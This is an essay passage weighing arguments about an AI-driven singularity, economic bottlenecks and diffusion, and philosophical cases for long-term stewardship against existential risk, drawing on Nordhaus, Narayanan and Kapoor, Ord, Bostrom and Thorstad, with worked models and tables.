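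Thorstad's next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest cannot shrink at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of them can delay the whole loop. The smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and packing them more tightly risks overheating them.

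These limits matter less the further away they are. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus is also sceptical of a singularity, but he doesn't think energy will prevent one. The ENIAC, an early computer, needed about 55 watts for each operation per second. A modern desktop needs about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, so the energy per operation has fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion.

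Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponentially more computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

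Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. Thorstad asks his opponents for a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizons have since become a candidate, but a defender of the singularity hypothesis would still have to show that an AI model able to complete tasks twice as long is also about twice as good at designing AI.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more successful. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so his example can't show that high returns would last through many generations of machines. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably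 more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work.

Walsh draws the same distinction. He observed in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but that people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. That was a fair point then, but companies now use AI heavily to develop AI. His argument from computational complexity holds up better. For some problems, each additional item doubles the work of finding an exact solution, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Programs often find good approximate solutions, but Walsh points out that approximation has limits too.

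Together these arguments make a rise of many orders of magnitude look doubtful, but they are much weaker against a shorter burst. Thorstad himself says that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

### Methods, applications and diffusion

Thorstad questions whether AI could improve so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that society would change slowly even if it did. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations remaining in control.

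Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people call AI progress into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of use, sometimes with new laws, habits and forms of organisation. They think that both benefits and risks come mainly from use, so their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

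Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use simple, decades-old statistical techniques, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

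Turning methods into products can also be slow. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but it took more than two decades because each round puts people at risk. Many organisations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry or even in each firm. AI would probably need experiments on people to gain new knowledge about medicine or economic policy, and no society is likely to let those experiments multiply at the speed of software.

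Their main historical example is electricity, which had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little efficiency at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required new buildings, more freedom for workers, and different hiring and training.

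Narayanan and Kapoor also think that tests of AI make this last part of the process look shorter than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall, which language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement about strategy, which is hard to test because reasonable lawyers disagree about it.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines overtake people. It argues that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more, and that people have gained it through tools and knowledge rather than better brains. On this view, AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.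 It gives little weight to experiments in which people give up a small bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

Comparing AI with people who use AI does not show who makes the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A person who always defers plays as well as the machine but makes none of the decisions. If the same happened in business or government, people with AI would be as capable as AI alone, but this would give little assurance that people were in control.

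The argument from diffusion is also weakest inside AI companies, where a feedback loop would begin. These companies understand their models best, can use them before anyone else, and don't need to persuade hospitals or regulators before trying them in their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement might bring unbounded speed-ups in methods, but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually than in a single breakthrough. A gradual increase doesn't rule out an explosion, since an explosion doesn't depend on a single breakthrough in models such as Tadepalli's.

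AI might also shorten the lags. With past technologies, people had to redesign factories and write new procedures, and a capable enough AI could do some of that work. But it could not give a patient's consent or shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. So diffusion will probably become faster but not instantaneous, and the history of electricity is only a rough guide to how long it will take.

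### How far use lags ability

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% within three years. But computers were expensive, whereas chatbots can be free, and computers may well have spread faster when measured by hours of use.

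Use has grown since then. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. At that rate, about half of firms would use AI by 2031. But this measure doesn't distinguish firms that have tried a chatbot from firms that have reorganised their work around AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the reorganisation matters most.

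Programming is a useful test of the argument, because AI is good at it and the tools are easy to install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A bottleneck would produce this pattern. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, testing and reviewing take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. Even instantaneous coding would make them only 1.6 times as frequent.

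The numbers fit a temporary lag equally well, since teams may not have reorganised yet, or AI may soon take over testing and review. The finding does show that a large gain in one task can bring a much smaller gain in output, even in an industry with few physical constraints.

### The slowest essential part

Economists express the general argument with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which also determines whether a shortage of computing power would stop the research loop. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily information can replace everything else in the economy. Nordhaus points out that consumers may love their phones but cannot eat what the phones produce. Production also takes labour, energy and materials, as well as information.

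His model has two inputs, labour and *information capital*, such as computers and software. The growth of output is

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where $g_A$ is the rate at which information capital becomes more productive, $g_K$ is the growth in its quantity and $g_L$ is the growth of labour. The weight $\alpha$ is capital's share of national income, and it changes as capital becomes more abundant.

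- If $\sigma$ is below 1, information capital becomes so cheap that its share of income shrinks towards zero. Growth falls to the growth rate of labour, so output per person stops rising.
- If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the share stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate.
- If $\sigma$ is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with information capital, and $\alpha$ rises towards 1.

In the third case, information capital eventually produces almost everything, including more information capital. If it becomes more productive at a constant rate $h$, growth approaches

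$$g_Y = h + s\,c\,e^{ht} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest, $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out and $c$ is a constant. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, but it is finite at every date. What Nordhaus calls the Singularity is therefore unbounded acceleration without a finite-time singularity. It also requires no machine that does research, since $h$ never changes.

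In his simulation, $\sigma$ is 1.25, $h$ is 10% a year and labour is constant. Output growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though workers receive a shrinking share of output.

Nordhaus also considers demand. If consumers spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest, average growth would rise, but never above the growth rate of the fastest-growing sector. Using data on 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found that spending has shifted slightly away from such goods, which has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

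He then ran six tests on the production side:

| What the test measures | Finding for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | $\sigma$ is close to 1 and may be on either side | Ambiguous |
| Whether productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
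| Capital relative to output | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains, visible as faster productivity growth outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He calculated the dates by extending the two favourable trends to the level at which the economy in his simulation grows by more than 20% a year. His data end in 2015 at the latest, and even the 2021 version of his paper came out before the current generation of AI models. The tests cover an economy that had barely begun to use AI, so they can't show what the recent models will do.

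The method also favours late dates. Nordhaus extends capital's share of income in a straight line, which he admits is primitive, but the acceleration he is testing for might make that share rise faster. Participants in a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, objected that he used little data, all of it short-term, and a model with strong assumptions. One of them added that a singularity a century away would still be one of the most important facts about the future. An early feedback loop inside a few AI companies would barely show up in national accounts. The tests are more useful as the running scoreboard that Nordhaus wanted, which economists can update with new data.

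When $\sigma$ is below 1, the outcome depends on how much of the economy machines can take over. Suppose that a share $a$ of all tasks, measured by what people now spend on them, becomes free and unlimited, while the others stay as they are. Total output then rises by a factor of

$$(1-a)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks that become unlimited | Rise in output, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Rise in output, $\sigma = 0.25$ |
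|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

Each of these is a single rise in the level of output. For growth to keep accelerating, machines must keep taking over the remaining tasks, which the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, which is calibrated to historical U.S. data, machines gradually automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but slowly. Output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060.

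This is the best economic argument against an imminent singularity, because it starts from the premise that AI will accelerate growth and shows why the acceleration may be hard to notice. Its weakness is that it relies on the past pace of automation. If AI automated the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines automated others, the weak links would limit growth for a much shorter time.

The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) showed that if AI could do nearly all human work, growth could be hyperbolic even if ideas become much harder to find. In a simplified version of their argument, AI workers are a kind of capital that can produce more of itself, like the robots in the chip-production loop. This alone produces exponential growth, at a rate that rises as technology improves. Even if ideas are hard to find, the effort to find them grows along with the economy, so technology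 keeps improving and growth keeps speeding up.

The software loop has a stricter condition because its stock of chips is fixed, while in this argument the economy can build more of everything. The argument can still fail if a scarce input cannot grow along with the others and matters enough to outweigh the gains from new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu think such explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

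The economic dispute is largely about whether it is realistic to assume the automation of "nearly all human work". Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to keep changing, because automated tasks lose value and people turn to others, including some that don't exist yet. Nordhaus describes a race between automating tasks and inventing new ones, in which people have so far kept up. But he thinks truly superintelligent machines would win, because they would also take over the work of automating the new tasks.

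### A conditional forecast

Since their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) replied to readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called their framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He argued that people should take this possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

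In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of AI progress does. They contrast this with the view, which they attribute to many AI executives, that superintelligence would simply remove such bottlenecks. Their position is more careful than a flat denial of the singularity, and harder to refute. The paper also sets out their plan to gather evidence on self-improvement as well as on diffusion. Their research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, was founded in November 2026.

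Both sides could be partly right for a while if AI research accelerated sharply inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and factories changed at their usual pace. Slow growth in the wider economy would then be poor evidence against a feedback loop in AI research, and it would be hard to infer from fast research progress that the economy was about to speed up.

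## The view that growing power alone calls for stewardship

Several philosophers and scientists argue that humanity must look after its long-run future because it now has the power to destroy that future. Their argument does not depend on whether AI research is speeding up or how soon firms and hospitals will adopt the results. If it works, someone who expects no singularity has much the same reason to be careful as someone who expects one soon.

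### Power and responsibility

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-American philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) gave an early and very general version of this view. He claimed that older ethics assumed people could do little lasting harm. He quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that admires human skill at sailing, ploughing and hunting, but calls the Earth deathless and unwearied however often people plough it. In his account, people expected nature to carry on even if cities fell. Their moral rules, such as "love thy neighbour", therefore dealt with people alive at the same time, and they left distant consequences to fate or providence.

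Modern technology changed this by making people able to damage the whole biosphere. Jonas holds that this power made them responsible for the biosphere. He thinks Kant's ethics can't express the new duty, because Kant asks whether everyone could follow the same rule without contradiction, and the idea of humanity ending contains no contradiction. Jonas proposes a separate imperative, that the effects of people's actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it to governments, since private conduct rarely has effects on that scale.

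Jonas adds a duty to know what one's actions will do, but warns that people cannot fully meet it because their knowledge of how to act exceeds their ability to predict the consequences. Nuclear winter is a later example. Ord (2020) explains in *The Precipice* that early fears about nuclear war centred on fallout and the ozone layer. Only in the 1980s did attention shift to smoke from burning cities, which could darken the sky for years and starve people in every country. By then, the superpowers had been building up their arsenals for decades. Jonas considers this kind of ignorance itself a reason for restraint.

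Jonas admitted in the lecture that he did not know how to prove the duty, and he later based it on metaphysics rather than religion in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Other writers have mostly relied on the simpler idea that losing the whole future would be extremely bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilisation was only a few thousand years old and the Earth would stay habitable for at least a billion more. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history". He wrote that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon have even greater powers.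 If they acted wisely over the next few centuries, he argued, humanity would get through its most dangerous period.

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets an intelligent species discovers science, quickly builds things that can alter its world, and then either limits their use or perishes. He thought humans were in danger because they had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise".

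Ord says that the threat from people first exceeded the threat from nature with the first atomic test, in July 1945. That is a little early if the threat means an arsenal large enough to end civilisation, because the United States had only a handful of bombs that year. The date makes more sense as the moment when people first set off an atomic explosion.

The comparison with nature relies on humanity's long record of survival, about 2,000 centuries. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), Ord argues that natural risk can't be as high as 1% a century. At that level, the chance of surviving so long would be

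$$0.99^{2000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one in 500 million. The record is less informative about smaller risks. At one in 1,000 a century, humanity would still have had a 14% chance of getting this far. Other species help to narrow it down. Mammal species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a risk of roughly one in 10,000 a century. This is also Ord's estimate for all natural causes together. Looking at other species partly answers the worry that only survivors can examine their own record, because people can also study species that died out.

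No comparable record exists for the dangers people create. Nuclear weapons are 81 years old. If they had carried a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation would still have had a 44% chance of lasting until now. Survival since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

### The argument in steps

These writers differ in detail, but the core of their argument is roughly this:

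1. People have the power to end humanity's future, through extinction or through a collapse from which it could never recover.
2. While they have this power, there is a real chance that they will use it, on purpose or by accident.
3. Ending humanity's future would be far worse than a disaster from which it recovers.
4. People can make this less likely by acting beforehand.
5. Anyone who can ruin something so valuable, and can reduce the chance of doing so at a reasonable cost, ought to reduce it.

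It follows that people ought to take care of the long-run future now.

Only the first two premises are about power, and both concern its *level*, meaning what people can already do. The others, about value, prevention and duty, would be just as true if technology stood still. Many versions of the argument add that power is growing faster than wisdom, so the danger will increase. That claim compares the *rate* at which power grows with how quickly people learn to manage it. None of these claims requires *acceleration*, a rise in the growth rate.

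Proponents of this view often mention acceleration too. Ord writes of "rapidly accelerating technological power", and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked, introduced his book by saying that technology was accelerating faster than ever. Acceleration may help to explain how people reached the threshold, but the view does not depend on it, because thousands of nuclear warheads exist whether or not progress has slowed since the 1970s.

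The premise about value is philosophically the most controversial, but a weaker version would still support a good deal of caution. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can agree that the deaths of eight billion living people would be a disaster worth great effort to prevent. But they would have no reason to share Parfit's view that the last 1% matters most, so the case for giving special attention to catastrophes that humanity cannot recover from would be much weaker.

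### What level, rate and acceleration each add

Suppose that the world's arsenals never change, and that each year brings a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Over a century, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%$$

Over five centuries the probability is about 63%. Nobody in this example invents anything or builds another bomb, so the existing level of power is enough to create a serious risk.

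A 0.2% annual chance of nuclear war is not unreasonable, given the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Ord describes how the captain of a Soviet submarine, under depth charges and out of radio contact, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on the three other submarines in the group, but this one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. American planners also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war between the superpowers at 10% to 50%. At 10%, one such crisis every fifty years would average 0.2% a year. He also warns against treating the chance of nuclear war as the chance of human extinction, which is much lower.

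Faster growth leaves less time to deal with each danger. Suppose new dangerous technologies arrive at a steady pace, and each carries a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe for the twenty years people need to make it safe.

| A new danger arrives every | Average number not yet made safe | Chance of catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.5 | 10% |
| 20 years | 1 | 18% |
| 10 years | 2 | 33% |
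| 5 years | 4 | 55% |

In each row the pace is constant, and so is the yearly risk. Acceleration would move the world down the table, but only if the twenty years stayed at twenty, because people who learned to respond twice as fast could cope with dangers arriving twice as often. The risk therefore depends on how fast new dangers arrive relative to how fast laws, treaties and safety methods catch up. There is some reason to worry that these will fall behind, since treaties take years to negotiate however fast research moves, but that worry is as much about institutions as about technology.

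The table also assumes that people get the chance to learn. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord says that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that this method can't be used on a disaster that ends everything. Gradual growth often causes smaller accidents first, which people can study, but a sudden jump might not.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses two calculations about nuclear weapons to show that some mistakes can be corrected and others cannot. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but humanity could survive the error and correct it. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project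 had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. If they had been wrong, no one would have survived to correct the mistake.

A single discovery can increase destructive power by a large factor even when the economy, and technology on average, are growing at their usual pace rather than accelerating. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which came from a particular discovery in physics, did as much damage as thousands of ordinary bombs.

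### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. They also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

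To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists investigated. If bombs were that easy to make, somebody would use them. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 800 people worldwide. Governments could not remove every piece of glass and metal, and they could hardly keep the method secret, since other physicists would rediscover it.

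Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to accept mass destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. This can be much less severe than extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity is certain to survive.

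Easy bombs are only one way for a world to be vulnerable. Bostrom describes three others:

- Powerful states might have strong reasons to use a weapon first. This could have happened in the Cold War if submarines had been easy to track, since neither side could then have counted on being able to strike back.
- Millions of people might each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as with a version of global warming that raised temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees.
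- A technology might carry a hidden danger that even careful and cooperative people would miss, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet.

The hypothesis is about a level of technology, and growth matters only because it brings people to that level. If each major invention has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, then 1,000 inventions give a 63% chance of drawing at least one, whether they take fifty years or five hundred. Slower progress would still help if people used the time to prepare. Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable.

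He is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right, though the past draws deserve more weight than he gives them. If people had made 10,000 significant inventions without a black ball, the rate of black balls among similar inventions would probably be below about one in 3,000. But inventions build on one another, and most of those 10,000 came from people who could not have destroyed civilisation with any tool they had, so they are a poor guide to what biologists might discover next.

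### Power that protects

One objection is that power also makes people safer. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, the first demonstration that people could deflect one. Ord agrees with much of this. Life expectancy has more than doubled since the Industrial Revolution, and he writes that without technology, natural disasters would eventually drive humanity to extinction.

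Protection against nature cannot outweigh the new man-made dangers, because the natural risk was so small. If all natural causes together have a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in a century, removing them reduces the risk by only that much. A man-made risk of one in 600, a hundredth of Ord's estimate for this century, would be more than sixteen times as large. The natural risk may also have changed. *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) points out that there are a thousand times as many people as for most of human history, and that crowding farm animals together gives diseases more chances to cross over to humans. Some of what medicine achieves therefore only offsets dangers that growth created.

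To offset the dangers that technology creates, protective technology has to work against man-made threats as well as natural ones. Some of it does, since a vaccine can work as well against an engineered virus as against a natural one. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it for another eleven months. There is still no dependable defence against a large nuclear attack. The outcome depends on whether the dangerous or the protective technology arrives first, and on how quickly people can deploy the protection.

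This objection refutes the claim that more power always means more danger, since one could reasonably expect risk to fall as technology advances if defences improve faster than weapons. But the five premises don't include that claim, and the need to get defences in place early enough is itself a reason for deliberate care.

### How much depends on the estimates

Ord puts the existential risk in the twentieth century at about one in 100, and in the present one at about one in six. An existential risk, as he uses the term, threatens the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which includes an inescapable dictatorship as well as extinction. His book divides the figure for the next hundred years by cause:

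| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Critics can fairly object that these estimates are judgements. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, and no accepted model yields one in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord agrees, but he gives numbers because a phrase such as "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%, and he expects to revise them. Other careful people give much lower figures. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100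 at 6%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 1%. These figures cover only extinction, so they should be somewhat lower than Ord's, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The gap between one in six and one in 100 matters less to the basic argument than it seems to, because even a 1% chance of losing everything within a lifetime is far more than people accept from aircraft or power stations, and a hundred times Ord's estimate of the risk from nature. The gap matters much more for deciding how much to give up for safety, since the two estimates could justify very different amounts.

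Nearly all of the one-in-six risk in the table comes from technologies that Ord expected to become more powerful during the century, and AI alone accounts for more than half. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which people could already cause in 2020, add up to about 0.3%. That is still thirty times the natural risk, so the present level of power is enough to make people the main threat to their own future. Someone who thought that technology would stop advancing tomorrow should therefore accept the duty of stewardship but reject the comparison with Russian roulette.

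Ord's claim that the danger cannot last also depends on the high figure. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so he concludes that people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves fairly soon. At 0.3% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 97%, and the danger could last for a very long time.

### Present dangers and conditional futures

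Because so much of the total comes from future technology, it is open to an objection from Nordmann, the philosopher who compared the inventions of his lifetime with those of his grandmother's. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised a habit he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with something that might become possible, then draws a consequence that needs attention now, as if the possibility were already a fact. For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some enthusiasts then claimed that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder.

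Nordmann objects that moral concern is scarce, and that people who direct it at futures that aren't credible have less for the present. He accuses Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as requiring people to take seriously anything they can't be sure is impossible. He compares the argument to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof.

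Nordmann's contrast with global warming supports the argument for stewardship. He says people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. The reality of nuclear weapons is even easier to establish, because they already exist. Nordmann also cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued in the 1960s that atomic weapons had placed all later history under a permanent threat of extinction. An argument for stewardship based on the present level of power therefore doesn't depend on the kind of "if" Nordmann attacks.

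The case from future power does contain a prediction, but its defenders can reply that they treat it as a probability. Someone who gives engineered pandemics a one in 30 chance isn't treating them as a fact, and has a reason to act early if safeguards take longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. This is a good reply up to a point, but when the stakes are the whole future, even a tiny probability can seem to justify action, so it matters a great deal where the probability comes from. Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers mostly reflects how little anyone knows about them. The worry about engineered pandemics has better support, since in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail.

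## Whether long-run stewardship needs the danger to end

Losing humanity's future would be worse the longer that future would otherwise last. If every century carries a high risk of extinction, the future is probably short even if people survive this century. An argument for stewardship based on the size of the future may therefore work only if the danger ends, and a singularity is one thing that might end it.

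### The value of one safer century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sets out the problem with a model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$ of extinction, and a century counts only if people survive it. The expected value of the future is then

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

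At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$. Their chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. If they survive, they gain this century and the expected value of everything after it:

$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

The value of the reduction is therefore

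$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk cancels out because, when it is higher, the same proportional cut prevents extinction more often but saves a future that is shorter by the same factor. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth $0.1v$, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, by contrast, is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $0.005v$ when the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ when it is 0.2%.

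If $v$ stands for eight billion people living for a hundred years, $0.1v$ is still a lot, since it equals ten years of life for each of them. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that the best ways to reduce existential risk have *astronomical* value, far more than relieving poverty or disease. If that were true, even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh most other good works. But in this model, a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth is worth less than one year of one person's life.

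Defenders could reply that future centuries will be better or more populous than this one. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth $0.5v$. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth $4.5v$. Defenders could also hope for lasting effects, and an action that cut the risk by 10% in *every* future century would be worth $0.56v$. These values are all improvements, but they are far from astronomical.

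### If the danger ends

The better reply is that the risk won't stay at 20%. Sagan thought that a species which survives its discovery of dangerous technology may pass through a "time of perils" into safety. Suppose that the risk is $r$ in this century and $q$ in every later one. Surviving this century then gives people

$$v + \frac{v(1-q)}{q} = \frac{v}{q}$$

and a proportional cut of $f$ in this century's risk is worth

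$$fr \times \frac{v}{q} = \frac{frv}{q}$$

With $f$ at 10%, $r$ at 20% and $q$ at 0.01%, this comes to $200v$, compared with $0.1v$ if the danger never ends. The same action is 2,000 times as valuable if the danger later ends.

When the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, people who survive this one still have to survive the others, and the value becomes

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-q)}{q}$$

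The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | $2v$ | $20v$ | $200v$ |
| 2 centuries | $1.6v$ | $16v$ | $160v$ |
| 5 centuries | $0.9v$ | $8.3v$ | $82v$ |
| 10 centuries | $0.4v$ | $2.8v$ | $27v$ |
| 20 centuries | $0.1v$ | $0.4v$ | $3v$ |
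| 50 centuries | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |

So the danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. In *High risk, low reward*, the revised version of his paper, Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

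Thorstad also points out a tension in the case for a safe future. People who think the risk is high usually blame the destructive power of new technology. Later technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise, and they need a reason to expect it to fall instead.

### Wisdom and institutions

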